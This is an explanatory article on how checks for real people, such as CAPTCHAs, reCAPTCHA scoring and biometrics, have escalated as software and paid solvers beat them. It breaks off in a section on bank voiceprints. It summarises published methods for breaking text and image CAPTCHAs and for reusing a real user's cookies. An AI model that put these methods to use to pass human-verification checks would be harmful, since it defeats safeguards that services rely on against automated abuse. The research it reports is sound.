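# How checks for real people escalate as AI learns to pass them

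## What a check for real people does, and what happens when it is beaten

Websites, banks and government offices use automated checks to decide whether a visitor is a real person, and sometimes whether that person owns the account they are trying to open. The best known is the CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which the visitor must complete before continuing. Services need these checks because an internet connection does not by itself show who or what is using it.

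The web's first checks for real people were images of warped letters. The search engine AltaVista began showing them in 1997, according to Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University named them CAPTCHAs a few years later. Next, visitors had to click every traffic light in a grid of photographs. Opening a bank account may now involve a selfie video and a photograph of a passport. In April 2026 Google launched a check in which visitors use a phone to scan a QR code on the screen. Google product manager Zhen (2026) wrote in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that it should make automated fraud "economically unviable".

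The letters take a visitor a few seconds. The QR code also takes a few seconds, but it requires an iPhone or Android phone that meets Google's minimum software version. Google still labels the check an experimental preview and keeps picture and sound puzzles for people who cannot complete it. Even so, the trend is toward escalation, which means replacing a beaten check with one that requires more effort, data or equipment from everyone, including real people.

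### Which question the check answers

The checks in that sequence test for different things. Warped letters and traffic lights test whether the visitor is a person, while the selfie video tests whether the visitor is the right person. A bank needs the second kind of check because a thief holding someone else's unlocked phone is a person and will pass any CAPTCHA. A forum that wants to keep out spam programs doesn't need to know who its visitors are. In *When AI Bots Look Human*, written for a company that develops an alternative, Siquiera (2026) complains that services routinely identify people when they only need to know that a person is there.

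Later, services also needed to check that a person had no other account. A ticket tout with forty accounts can truthfully prove he is human for each one. Security researchers call posing as many people a Sybil attack. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital token to address this problem. The issuer gives each person at most one token, and the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service. The services cannot link these pseudonyms, even if they collude with the issuer. In theory, a service could therefore learn only that a visitor is a real person with a single account.

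Checks often fail because they test for the wrong thing, even when the result is correct. When an attacker pays a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, known as human relay, the CAPTCHA works as designed because a person did solve it, but that person isn't the one who gets access.

### Two ways to be wrong

Most modern checks turn their evidence into a score and compare it with a threshold. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a phone in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. During set-up, the phone stores a mathematical summary of a finger or face, called a template. Each time someone tries to unlock it, the phone makes a new template and opens if the similarity score between the two is high enough. Checks on behaviour work the same way. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, and most sites set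 the threshold at 0.5, as Rijo reports in *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026).

The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes or impostors that a check lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of honest users that it turns away. Raising the threshold for passing lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is their shared value at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is useful for comparing systems, but few services would want to run at that threshold, because the two errors are not equally harmful to a bank or a comment form.

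NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require that a biometric system (one that recognises people by body or behaviour) wrongly match at most 1 impostor in 10,000, and recommend that fewer than 5% of genuine users fail to match. The old limit on wrong matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

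The 1-in-10,000 figure covers impostors who show their own face to someone else's account without trying to fool the camera. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), expressly excludes people who try to subvert the system. For impostors who show the camera a photo or a mask (a presentation attack), NIST recommends a ceiling of 7%, which is 700 times as high. A vendor's false acceptance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which fakes the vendor tested.

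### When the fakes get better

Suppose a check gives every visitor a score. The scores of honest users form a bell curve, and the scores of fakes form another of equal width, lower down the scale. "Width" is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a bell curve spreads. The defender fixes the threshold so that 1% of fakes score above it, and on any bell curve that point lies 2.33 widths above the centre. If the honest curve's centre lies *d* widths above the fakes' centre, an honest user fails by scoring more than *d* − 2.33 widths below the honest average. The share who do so is:

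false rejection rate = Φ(2.33 − *d*)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, so Φ(0) is one half and Φ(−1.67) is about 5%. The table shows the result as the fakes improve, and what happens if the defender protects honest users instead.

| Distance between the centres | Honest users rejected, if 1% of fakes may pass | Fakes admitted, if the threshold stays where it was at 4 widths (so about 5% of honest users fail) | Equal error rate |
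|---|---|---|---|
| 4 widths | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 widths | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| 2 widths | 63% | 37% | 16% |

Honest users are the same in every row. They have the same faces and the same cameras; only the fakes have improved. Yet the share of honest people turned away goes from one in twenty to nearly two in three. (How many that makes for each fraud stopped depends on how rare fakes are among the visitors.)

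The damage also falls more heavily on some groups. A group's scores might run half a width below everyone else's, perhaps because the camera handles their skin tone badly. If so, the check rejects 12% of this group when the fakes' scores are 4 widths from everyone else's, and 43% when that gap narrows to 3. NIST rules out the obvious repair, a separate threshold for each group, as not feasible. It wants one fixed threshold that meets the wrong-match limit for all groups.

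Among real people, second tries mostly help those who failed by bad luck. Fiumara describes returning to the United States and having airport kiosks reject his face, however often he tried, because light was reflecting off his shaved head. He got through only when he used a kiosk in a better-shaded corner. Second tries also help fakes. A program that passes 1% of the time needs a hundred attempts on average, and one that passes 37% of the time needs fewer than three. NIST therefore requires delays after five consecutive failures, or after ten if the system also screens for copies. These delays depend on having an account to count failures against, which a CAPTCHA on a sign-up page lacks. That is one reason its designers relied on making each attempt cost something.

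Suppose the fakes a defender faces have moved from 4 widths away from real people to 2. If the defender leaves the threshold where it was, 37% of the fakes get through. Keeping that share at 1% means refusing 63% of honest customers, which probably no shop would tolerate for even a week. The defender's remaining option is to find a new signal on which people and fakes still differ.

If the new signal's errors are independent of the old one's, and the defender combines the two scores in the best way, the joint distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Adding a second signal as worn as the first, at 2 widths, gives 2.8 widths, and the check still rejects 31% of honest users. Getting back to 4 widths takes either one fresh signal of about 3.5 widths or three more worn ones, all independent of each other. Defenders use both approaches. Some checks ask for the user's face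 to try to get a single strong signal, while others combine many weak ones, such as cursor paths, typing rhythm, cookies and the reputation of the visitor's internet address. Both approaches require honest users to hand over more information than before.

The new signal can also be a poor one. Google has been testing a webcam check in which visitors make hand gestures. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, the software reduces the video to 21 hand coordinates and then deletes the video. James reported in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (2026) that testers got past the check with a stock photo.

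Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and the model does not cover an attacker who finds a trick that works every time. The larger simplification is that it treats attackers as the cause of every change. According to Rijo, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, dropped Google's CAPTCHA in 2020 and gave two reasons unrelated to better fakes: the data relationship with Google and Google's decision to start charging.

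### Intimate signals

New signals differ in how much they expose the person who gives them. A signal is intimate if it identifies the person, links their activity across services, or cannot be changed if someone steals it. The more of these conditions it meets, the more intimate it is.

As early as 2008, Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* noted that people can change a compromised social security number, whereas someone whose biometrics leak "has no recourse". ISO/IEC (2022) makes the same point, but adds that a person can enrol another finger or the other eye, until those run out. Thieves also don't need to break into a database to get biometrics. NIST notes that these traits are not secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and a good enough camera can capture an iris.

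Engineers have a partial answer called template protection. According to *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), it aims to stop anyone from matching one person's templates across two systems or rebuilding the original measurements from a template, and to let the service issue a new template after a theft. Where this works, a stolen database does much less harm. But template protection doesn't protect against a photograph of the face, and NIST describes the supply of such systems as limited.

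Ranked by the three questions, from least to most intimate, the main signals look like this:

| Signal | Identifies the person? | Changeable if stolen? | Links activity across services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a letter or picture puzzle | No | Nothing to steal | No |
| Record of behaviour | Sometimes | Cookies yes, habits hardly | Yes, where one company scores many sites |
| Voice | Yes | No | Yes, if services compare voiceprints (stored summaries of a voice) |
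| Face | Yes | No | Yes, and to photographs already online |
| Iris | Yes | No, apart from the other eye | Yes, unless the design prevents it |
| *Off the scale:* device attestation | Not by itself | Yes, with a new device | Depends on the design |

Some of these placings are arguable. A face is much easier to steal than an iris, so someone worried mainly about theft might swap the two. The iris comes last because it is better at picking one person out of millions, which also makes it attractive for proving that nobody has enrolled twice. Behaviour is also hard to place, because NIST counts typing speed and mouse movements as biometrics, while the Illinois list of biometric identifiers includes voiceprints, iris scans and hand geometry but not those. Scoring by behaviour also tends to penalise people who avoid being linked. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at Padua University, told Communications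 of the ACM that a privacy-minded user who clears everything ends up looking "like a machine".

Device attestation is a signed statement from a phone or computer that it is genuine hardware running approved software. It does fairly well on the three questions, since it need not name anyone and a person can replace a phone. But the questions don't cover its dependence on particular hardware and software. On Android, Google's QR-code check requires Google Play services, which versions of Android without Google's software normally lack, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*. Owners of phones without Play services can't pass that check, even though they expose nothing. In its listing for the companion iPhone app, Google promises to use the device's capabilities to verify that its owner is human, which means Google is judging the person by their equipment.

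### Where the contest could lead

NIST considers it normal for a means of proving identity to become less resistant to attack as threats evolve. If each new signal weakens in this way, what happens in the long run?

The escalation may end with a check that fakes cannot pass and honest people can tolerate. Adler and colleagues thought in August 2024 that such a check could rest on AI's inability to pass for a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. Escalation may instead stall, with services keeping half-beaten checks because they still stop the laziest attackers and nothing better is available. Or it may mainly burden honest users, who would have to provide more time, data and equipment at every round while fraud stayed about where it was. The outcome may differ between a bank and a comment form.

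## 2000 to 2014: distorted text and the people paid to read it

AltaVista's warped letters worked well in practice, but its engineers had designed them only to defeat off-the-shelf software for reading scanned print. The group at Carnegie Mellon that introduced the CAPTCHA in 2000 wanted a test based on theory. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot had run a poll on the best graduate school for computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon had written programs that voted for their university thousands of times. Students at MIT responded the next day with their own programs. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Free email services had a more serious version of the problem, as programs were opening thousands of accounts a minute. Yahoo adopted one of the group's puzzles, a single distorted word, to stop them.

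### A puzzle with an expiry date

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues developed the theory in *CAPTCHA* (2003). They noted that nobody can prove that no program will ever read a warped word, because the human brain can read it and, on a mechanistic view, the brain is a program. Cryptographers face a similar problem, so they assume that some task, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for an attacker, and then prove that breaking the code would require solving it. Von Ahn and colleagues took the same approach, using an unsolved AI problem instead of factoring.

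They call a test an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if any program that passes with probability above η would yield a solution to an AI problem that the field agrees is hard. The test's code must also be public. They ruled out a test that draws on a secret book, for instance, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI.

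This made either outcome useful. If programs failed the test, websites could tell people from programs, and if someone wrote a program that passed, AI gained a useful ability. That was no reason to think a test would last, and von Ahn and colleagues expected programs to pass eventually. They wrote that many AI researchers believed the field would one day solve every hard AI problem, and hoped that stating the problems precisely would speed this up. So every CAPTCHA eventually stops working, and a popular one probably does so sooner because it draws researchers to the problem.

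They suggested two ways to cope. After a break, designers can switch to a different unsolved problem. This is easier than replacing a broken code, because a puzzle only has to hold for the short time in which the visitor answers it, while a secret message may have to stay secret for years. Designers can also set several puzzles in a row. A program that reads one word in ten reads two in a row only one time in a hundred. People make mistakes too, though, so the site has to forgive some, and the number of puzzles then grows roughly as

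ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

where β is the success rate of people on one puzzle, η is that of the program, and ε is the error the site will tolerate in either direction. Suppose people read 90% of words correctly, and the site will turn away at most 5% of people and admit at most 5% of programs. Against a program that reads 10% of words, three puzzles are enough, with two correct answers needed to pass. Against one that reads 50%, it takes 13. Against one that reads 80%, it takes more than 130, which is a lot of reading for an email account.

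### Cutting the word into letters

Yahoo's puzzle was soon broken. Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, identified its word 92% of the time. On a harder puzzle, which asked for three words from one cluttered image, they succeeded 33% of the time. Their program described each shape by features that clutter and bending changed little, then matched it to known shapes with similar descriptions. This was a general method for recognising objects, so breaking the puzzle had advanced AI research, as intended. Blum, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, was "grateful", according to *Up to the Challenge*, a 2002 article in SIAM News. Udi Manber of Yahoo also took it well, but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, raised the success rate on Yahoo's puzzle to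 99% in 2004, and Yahoo introduced a new puzzle that August.

Most later programs cleaned up the image, cut it into single characters, and then recognised each one. Recognition was the easy part, since by 2011 ordinary learning software could identify single handwritten digits at least 97% of the time. Test designers therefore tried to hide where one letter ended and the next began.

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, measured how well they had hidden it. They trained a program called Decaptcha on up to 500 examples of each of 15 popular puzzles, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. They counted a puzzle as broken if at least 1% of the program's answers were right. By that standard it broke 13 of the 15, with success rates from 2% to 93%. Some of the results:

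| Site | Obstacle to cutting out the letters | Share of Decaptcha's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | Busy background from game screenshots | 70% |
| eBay | Letters pushed together, always six | 43% |
| Slashdot | Thick lines across the whole word | 35% |
| Digg | Thin lines across the letters | 20% |
| Baidu | Letters pushed together with a line, always four | 5% |
| Google | Letters pushed together, varying in number and width | 0% |

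Several of these breaks did little for AI. On eBay, Decaptcha couldn't find the gaps between characters, but it could guess where they were because there were always six characters of about the same width. On Slashdot, which used real words, a spellchecker helped raise its success from 24% to 35%. The 2003 bargain promised that a break would at least solve a useful problem, and knowing how many characters eBay used doesn't solve one. (Yahoo's original puzzle had no formal proof behind it either, as von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged.)

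Google's own researchers did away with the cutting. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had built a program to read house numbers for Google Maps. Their neural network takes in the whole image and estimates how many characters it contains and which character stands in each position. For a reading with *n* characters, the program multiplies these estimates:

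P(reading) = P(length is *n*) × P(1st character) × … × P(*n*th character)

The program then picks the reading with the highest product. Because it never has to cut the image into separate letters, crowding the letters together no longer protects them as it once did.

They trained a version of this network on millions of images from the hardest category of Google's reCAPTCHA and tested it on 100,000 others, of which it read 99.8% correctly. Google announced the result in April 2014 in *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter*. In the comments, one reader reported a 90% success rate and asked whether humans shouldn't do better.

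Goodfellow and colleagues said reCAPTCHA as a whole still worked, because Google already weighed other cues about the visitor, but they accepted that distorted text was much less useful as a test by itself. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for their 2011 study that its attacks and its advice to designers are obsolete, because researchers have since found general ways to break such puzzles.

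### What the distortion did to people

Until then, when a program broke a test, designers had usually made the text harder to read. According to *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011), a common goal was for people to succeed at least 90% of the time and programs at most 0.01% of the time. A program that fails 98 times out of 100 is still useful to a spammer with time to spare, while a person who fails three times in a row may well give up. A change that makes programs fail much more often may therefore not be worth making if it also makes people fail more often.

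Bursztein and colleagues tested several such changes separately. Switching from digits alone to a mix of digits, capitals and small letters cut their program's success from 100% to 92%, but cut people's from 98% to 82%. Of the techniques meant to prevent recognition, warping the characters lowered programs' success the most, to between 50% and 61% depending on the software. That was still far too high, and warping also lowered people's accuracy considerably, so the researchers advised against it. Pushing letters together was the best protection available in 2011, though past a certain point it sharply reduced human accuracy.

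By 2010, people were already struggling to solve CAPTCHAs. For *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010), Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues collected more than 318,000 answers to 21 kinds of puzzle, mostly from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. When three people saw the same image, all three agreed on the answer only 71% of the time on average. They agreed 93% of the time on images from the payment company Authorize.net, but only 35% of the time on those from the Russian email service mail.ru, which buried its letters under hundreds of other outlines. For sound puzzles, which sites offered to people who couldn't see the image, all three agreed 31% of the time, and workers gave up on about half of the tasks.

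Agreement among three people is a stricter standard than one person being right. If people err independently and rarely make the same mistake, 71% agreement means each person read about 89% of the images correctly, and 31% agreement means each person transcribed about 68% of the recordings correctly.

Ordinary visitors may have done better than this. eBay gave the researchers its records for a week in 2009, when visitors passed 98.5% of nearly 14 million puzzles, compared with 93% for the Mechanical Turk workers on eBay's images. Even so, visitors failed more than 200,000 puzzles in a week on a single website whose puzzle was fairly readable. Google later tried to make its text easier. In *Easy Does It* (2014), Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues describe two new designs for the company that put usability first. They began by testing puzzles on more than 27,000 respondents.

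### Readers for hire

Researchers wrote programs to break CAPTCHAs, but by 2010 people who wanted thousands of email accounts mostly paid others to solve the puzzles, which is the simplest form of human relay. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this trade as both customers and workers. Between September 2009 and February 2010 they bought solutions from eight services, sending each one a puzzle every five minutes, taken from a collection that covered 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. They also signed up as workers at two job sites to see which puzzles came in. To avoid helping spammers, they submitted each of those puzzles to the same service as paying customers and had its regular workers solve it.

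The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand solutions. Half of the answers came back within 14 seconds and three quarters within 20, which was fast enough for most websites. Seven of the eight services got 86% to 89% right. These figures are approximate because the researchers treated the most common answer as correct, and a manual check found that this method was wrong about 8% of the time. The largest service, Antigate, answered up to 41 puzzles a second, so it must have had at least 400 to 500 people at work.

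The workers earned very little. Advertisements offered them up to $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, but by 2010 the typical offer was 75 cents, and some workers got 50 cents. One owner told Motoyama and colleagues that he trained his workers to answer in 10 to 12 seconds. At that speed, a worker on 50 cents to $1 per thousand makes between 15 and 36 cents an hour, not counting time spent waiting for puzzles. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers asked them for the current time, in 14 languages, through images sent to the services. Most workers just retyped the question, but of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time, 78% were in the time zone that covers China. Krebs on Security (2012) found workers still solving CAPTCHAs for pennies a day.

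Motoyama and colleagues explain why software wasn't cheaper than human labour, even though running a program costs almost nothing. In most computer security contests, the attacker produces new material, such as a virus, and the defender has the harder job of recognising it, but CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. If a program that solves a type of puzzle 30% of the time costs $10,000 to write, it has to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it becomes cheaper than labour at 50 cents per thousand, and by then the website will probably have changed the puzzle. The researchers saw reCAPTCHA change its images soon after a program appeared that could read some of them. Xrumer, a $540 tool for posting spam on forums, could solve the standard puzzles of several major forum packages in 2008. The forums changed their puzzles, and in 2009 Xrumer's developer added a connection to human solving services.

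In 2010 defenders were keeping up with software, but that hardly mattered because attackers could pay people to solve the puzzles. Switching to a new kind of task didn't help much either. In December 2009 one of Microsoft's sites began asking visitors to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Less than six weeks later, a solving service called DeCaptcher was offering to solve these puzzles for $4 per thousand, double its normal price, and it got 46.5% of them right.

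Attackers could also trick people into solving CAPTCHAs for free. Koobface, a network of infected computers, showed the computers' owners a CAPTCHA disguised as a Microsoft system message. Motoyama and colleagues doubted that such tricks played a large part in the market, because they annoyed the people they relied on.

### A price on each account

A better puzzle can't keep hired workers out, because any puzzle they can't solve would also stop ordinary visitors. A CAPTCHA can make attackers pay to get in, and Motoyama and colleagues argued that websites should judge it by whether that cost exceeds what an attacker hopes to earn.

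The researchers used email spam as an example. An earlier study had estimated that one spam message for pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand solutions, solving the CAPTCHA on a new email account costs a tenth of a cent, so the spammer breaks even after about 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. The researchers warned against relying on the exact income figure, which came from one study of a different way of sending spam. Still, the calculation shows why the same puzzle might protect a little-read blog but not an email service.

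Making puzzles slower is a poor way to raise the price of solving them. Doubling the time from 10 seconds to 20 would have added at most about $1 per thousand solutions to the workers' wages in 2010, while each honest visitor lost another 10 seconds. Cheap labour also weakens one possible objection to Google's 2014 result, that few attackers could have collected millions of solved examples to train on. At $1 per thousand, a million solutions cost $1,000, although an attacker would still have needed to gather the images.

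As solutions got cheaper, websites had to catch abuse sooner or add other checks. By 2010 Google was texting codes to some people opening accounts, such as when several sign-ups came from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to find at any price. Unlike distorted text, a phone number can link a person's accounts across services. Letter-reading software probably contributed little to this early escalation, since Decaptcha still couldn't read Google's distorted text a year later.

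## 2014 to 2024: image grids and the scoring of behaviour

When Google announced in April 2014 that its network could read distorted text, it had already built part of the replacement. The year before, it had added a risk analysis to reCAPTCHA, based on what visitors did "before, during, and after" the puzzle (Shet, 2014, *Are you a robot?*). In December 2014 Google made this analysis the main check in a new version, reCAPTCHA v2. In most cases visitors only had to tick a box saying "I'm not a robot", but they also had to solve a puzzle if the analysis was inconclusive.

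It is unclear how far attackers forced this change. Shet, who managed the product, pointed to AI that could read the hardest text, but that AI was Google's own, and spammers had mostly hired people to read the text. Shet also wanted to spare visitors some typing, particularly on phones, where tapping photos of cats is easier than typing a warped word.

### Behind the checkbox

A program can tick a box too, so the tick alone doesn't prove that a user is human. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis worked out what reCAPTCHA v2 checked besides the click by testing it with browsers they controlled.

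When a page loaded, reCAPTCHA's code recorded details of the browser and checked for signs that software was operating it. When the visitor clicked the checkbox, the code sent the results to Google, along with the address of the page and any google.com cookie, a small file that lets Google recognise a browser it has seen before. If the visitor was logged in to Google, this also identified their account. Google's risk analysis turned this data into a confidence score. If the score was high enough, a tick appeared in the box; otherwise, the visitor had 55 seconds to solve a puzzle. A visitor who passed either way received a digital token that lasted about two minutes, which the website checked with Google.

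In the first image puzzles, visitors saw a sample picture, such as a glass of wine, and had to pick out which of nine others resembled it. By 2024 Google had three kinds of grid. One showed nine separate photos, another replaced each photo as the visitor clicked on it, and the third cut a single photo into sixteen squares.

Google also kept its hardest distorted text for the visitors it found most suspicious, although programs could already read such text better than people could. Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that Google was aiming it at people hired to solve the tests. If so, the text no longer tested whether a visitor was human and only slowed the hired solvers down.

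### Two attacks on the grid

Sivakorn and colleagues then wrote a program to solve the image puzzles. It sent each picture to existing general-purpose image-labelling services and software. If the task was to find wine, it selected any picture labelled "wine". For unclear cases, it used a classifier that had learned which labels tend to go with which requests. The program solved 70.78% of 2,235 live puzzles, taking about 19 seconds on each. A version that used no online services solved about 42%, at almost no cost.

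For comparison, the researchers sent 700 puzzles to DeCaptcher, the service that had offered to tell cats from dogs a few years earlier. It charged $2 per thousand, and its workers solved 321, or 46%. They might have improved with practice, but software had now overtaken hired labour, at least on this puzzle. The program needed little specialised work because other people had already taught computers to label photographs. The inventors of the CAPTCHA had hoped that breaking one would advance AI, but this one was broken using AI research done for other purposes.

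After the researchers reported their results, Google changed its risk analysis, removed the sample picture and began to require exact answers. Visitors had often been able to pass with one mistake, a sensible allowance because the pictures were small. The stricter rule made the puzzle harder for people as well as for the program.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) trained YOLO, a freely available model for recognising objects in images, on about 14,000 labelled pictures. Google's puzzles asked for only 13 kinds of object, such as buses, stairs and crosswalks. The final version of their program passed every CAPTCHA it was given on Google's demonstration page.

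Plesner and colleagues compare this 100% with the 68% to 71% in earlier work, but the figures measure different things. Sivakorn and colleagues counted single puzzles, while Plesner and colleagues let their program keep solving puzzles until Google accepted it. A program that passes 71% of puzzles and can keep trying will get through within four attempts more than 99% of the time. The newer model did make mistakes, as its first guess about a single picture was right 82.4% of the time. Plesner and colleagues also ran each set-up only 50 to 100 times, and a perfect record over so few runs is compatible with a true success rate of 94% to 97%.

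An attacker can usually keep trying as well, so the puzzle is still weak despite these qualifications. The risk analysis did better at least once. In an early set-up, the program passed about 20 times and then went through nearly 200 puzzles without Google accepting it. Its image recognition hadn't got worse, so Google had presumably stopped trusting it. Researchers were still publishing attacks on reCAPTCHA in 2026, including *Robot Visions*.

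### What a browsing history was worth

Plesner and colleagues also tested how much a visitor's past activity mattered by running the same program with an empty browser and then with the history and cookies of a real, active user logged in to Google. For comparison, one person solved puzzles in the second set-up.

| Visitor | Average number of puzzles before passing | Median | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
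| Program, empty browser | 8.4 | 5 | 58 |
| Program, real user's history and cookies | 2.7 | 2 | 8 |
| One person, with history and cookies | 3.5 | 2 | 15 |

With browsing history and cookies, the program faced a third as many puzzles as it did without them. The researchers added both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although websites can normally read only cookies. The gap between the program and the person could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the experiment tested only one person.

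Google confirms little about how this works. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions one cookie that reCAPTCHA needs for its risk analysis and says the google.com domain may have others. It answers a question about what session data reCAPTCHA collects by referring the reader to two contract documents and a security paper.

Outside researchers have had to infer the rest. In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues concluded that Google's tracking cookie played a crucial role and found no sign that mouse movements mattered. By 2024 mouse movements did seem to matter. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) also names tracking cookies as the main input, but its figures match those of Sivakorn and colleagues, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Google has changed the analysis at least once since then, possibly many times.

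Google has a reason to keep its signals secret, since attackers would know what to fake if it published them. But von Ahn and colleagues' 2003 definition requires a CAPTCHA's code to be public, so the risk analysis behind the checkbox doesn't qualify as one.

The reliance on cookies probably explains why privacy-minded visitors can look like machines. If a browser blocks tracking or clears its cookies, Google has little more history for it than for a program that has just started up. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports that visitors with no history with Google's services generally get relatively difficult puzzles. In effect, visitors choose between letting Google recognise them from site to site and spending more time on puzzles. A website can soften this tradeoff by loading reCAPTCHA from a different Google domain, which avoids google.com's other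 cookies, but visitors can't choose the domain themselves.

### A score instead of a puzzle

By March 2017 Google had stopped asking most visitors to tick the box, according to The Next Web's *Google's security AI is now so smart it doesn't need to ask* (2017). In 2018, reCAPTCHA v3 dropped the puzzle as well. The visitor does nothing, and the website receives only a score from 0 (very likely a program) to 1 (very likely genuine).

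The website then decides what to do with the score. Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, suggests that a site ask low scorers for a second proof of identity when they log in, send their riskier comments to a moderator, or limit their friend requests. Google also recommends running v3 in the background on ordinary pages as well as forms, because the scores improve with more data on what visitors do. A site using v3 may therefore be observing people who are just reading, whereas distorted text had appeared only where a site had something to protect, such as a sign-up form.

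Google defends all this by saying that it spares most people a puzzle. For v2, Shet reported that in one week more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress, and more than 80% at the games shop Humble Bundle, got through without one. That is a benefit, since people did so badly on the older puzzles. But Google chose which two sites to report, and it didn't say how many programs also got through.

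The percentages are also shares of traffic, not of people. Suppose one visit in five leads to a puzzle, and everyone visits ten times. If the puzzles are assigned at random, each person gets about two. If they depend on what is in the browser, one person in five might get a puzzle on every visit while the other four get none. The evidence on cookies suggests the real pattern is closer to the second case, though nobody outside Google can say how close.

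Google makes a stronger claim for v3, promising in its guide that it "will never interrupt your users". That is true of v3 itself, but Google also advises sites in the same guide to ask some low scorers for a code or an email confirmation, which does interrupt them. According to Plesner and colleagues, many sites fall back on v2's puzzles when v3 gives a low score. Sites without a fallback may lock out people whose browsing record isn't convincing enough. A visitor who fails a picture puzzle knows it and can try another, but someone whose comment is waiting for a moderator may never learn that a score was the reason.

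Websites can't easily tell how often this happens either. Google Cloud advises them to judge the scores by what visitors do later, for example by checking whether someone with a low score went on to send spam. But a site that turns low scorers away can't find out this way how many of them were people. In its guide, Google suggests running v3 for a while without acting on the scores, which would give a site some idea of its false rejection rate before it sets a threshold.

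### Two French fines

In 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined two companies partly for how they used reCAPTCHA. The first was Cityscoot, a scooter rental company fined €125,000. According to CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters*, the main complaint was that Cityscoot recorded each rented scooter's position every 30 seconds. But the company also used reCAPTCHA when customers opened an account or logged in, which sent information about their devices and apps to Google. Cityscoot had neither told customers about this nor asked for their consent.

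The second was NS Cards France, a payment company that CNIL fined €105,000 in December. According to CNIL's *Electronic payment*, the company's failure to ask for consent to reCAPTCHA potentially affected all 700,000 of its account holders. This fine also covered other failings, such as storing almost 50,000 passwords unencrypted. CNIL doesn't say how much of either fine was for reCAPTCHA.

French law requires a site to get a visitor's consent before reading or storing information on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2023-023 of 29 December 2023* (2023) accepts that a tool used only to secure logins for the benefit of users can be exempt. CNIL found that reCAPTCHA was not exempt, because it also let Google run its own analysis. NS Cards, which had six employees in 2023, argued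 that Google's explanations were too opaque for Google's customers to be blamed. CNIL answered that NS Cards had chosen the tool and was responsible for using it lawfully.

CNIL had no objection to CAPTCHAs as such, and the same decision mentions them as one acceptable way to protect accounts with shorter passwords. But asking for consent doesn't fit well with a security check. Visitors don't have much of a choice unless they can refuse the check and still get in, and an attacker's program could then do the same. NS Cards tried asking for consent and then replaced reCAPTCHA.

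Sheik (2026), in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, announced that from 2 April 2026 Google would handle reCAPTCHA data only on each website's instructions, and only to run the service and keep it secure. Until then, Google had largely decided for itself how and why to use the data (heise online, *No more data collection frenzy*). The new limits partly address CNIL's objection. But websites are now solely legally responsible for the data, and one customer asked how a website could instruct Google under an agreement that Google writes and the website can only accept. Sheik said the service would otherwise work as before, so the data still goes to Google.

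### Evidence that someone else holds

Visitors who read distorted text produced the evidence that they were human on the spot, and could see what the test required. Under reCAPTCHA v2 and v3, Google had collected much of the evidence before they arrived, often while they were doing something unrelated, and the website received only a pass or a score. Visitors couldn't look at this evidence or improve it by trying harder, and Google had little of it for someone who had avoided its services for years.

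A program can also use the record of a real person. Plesner and colleagues' program faced fewer puzzles because it carried the history and cookies of a real user, whom Google had good reason to trust.

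## 2016 to 2026: voiceprints at banks and cloned voices

For years, banks verified callers by asking for digits from a security number or for a mother's maiden name, which customers forgot and fraudsters stole. In the 2010s several banks started checking the caller's voice instead. They wanted quicker calls and something a thief couldn't look up, and better fakes had little to do with the change.

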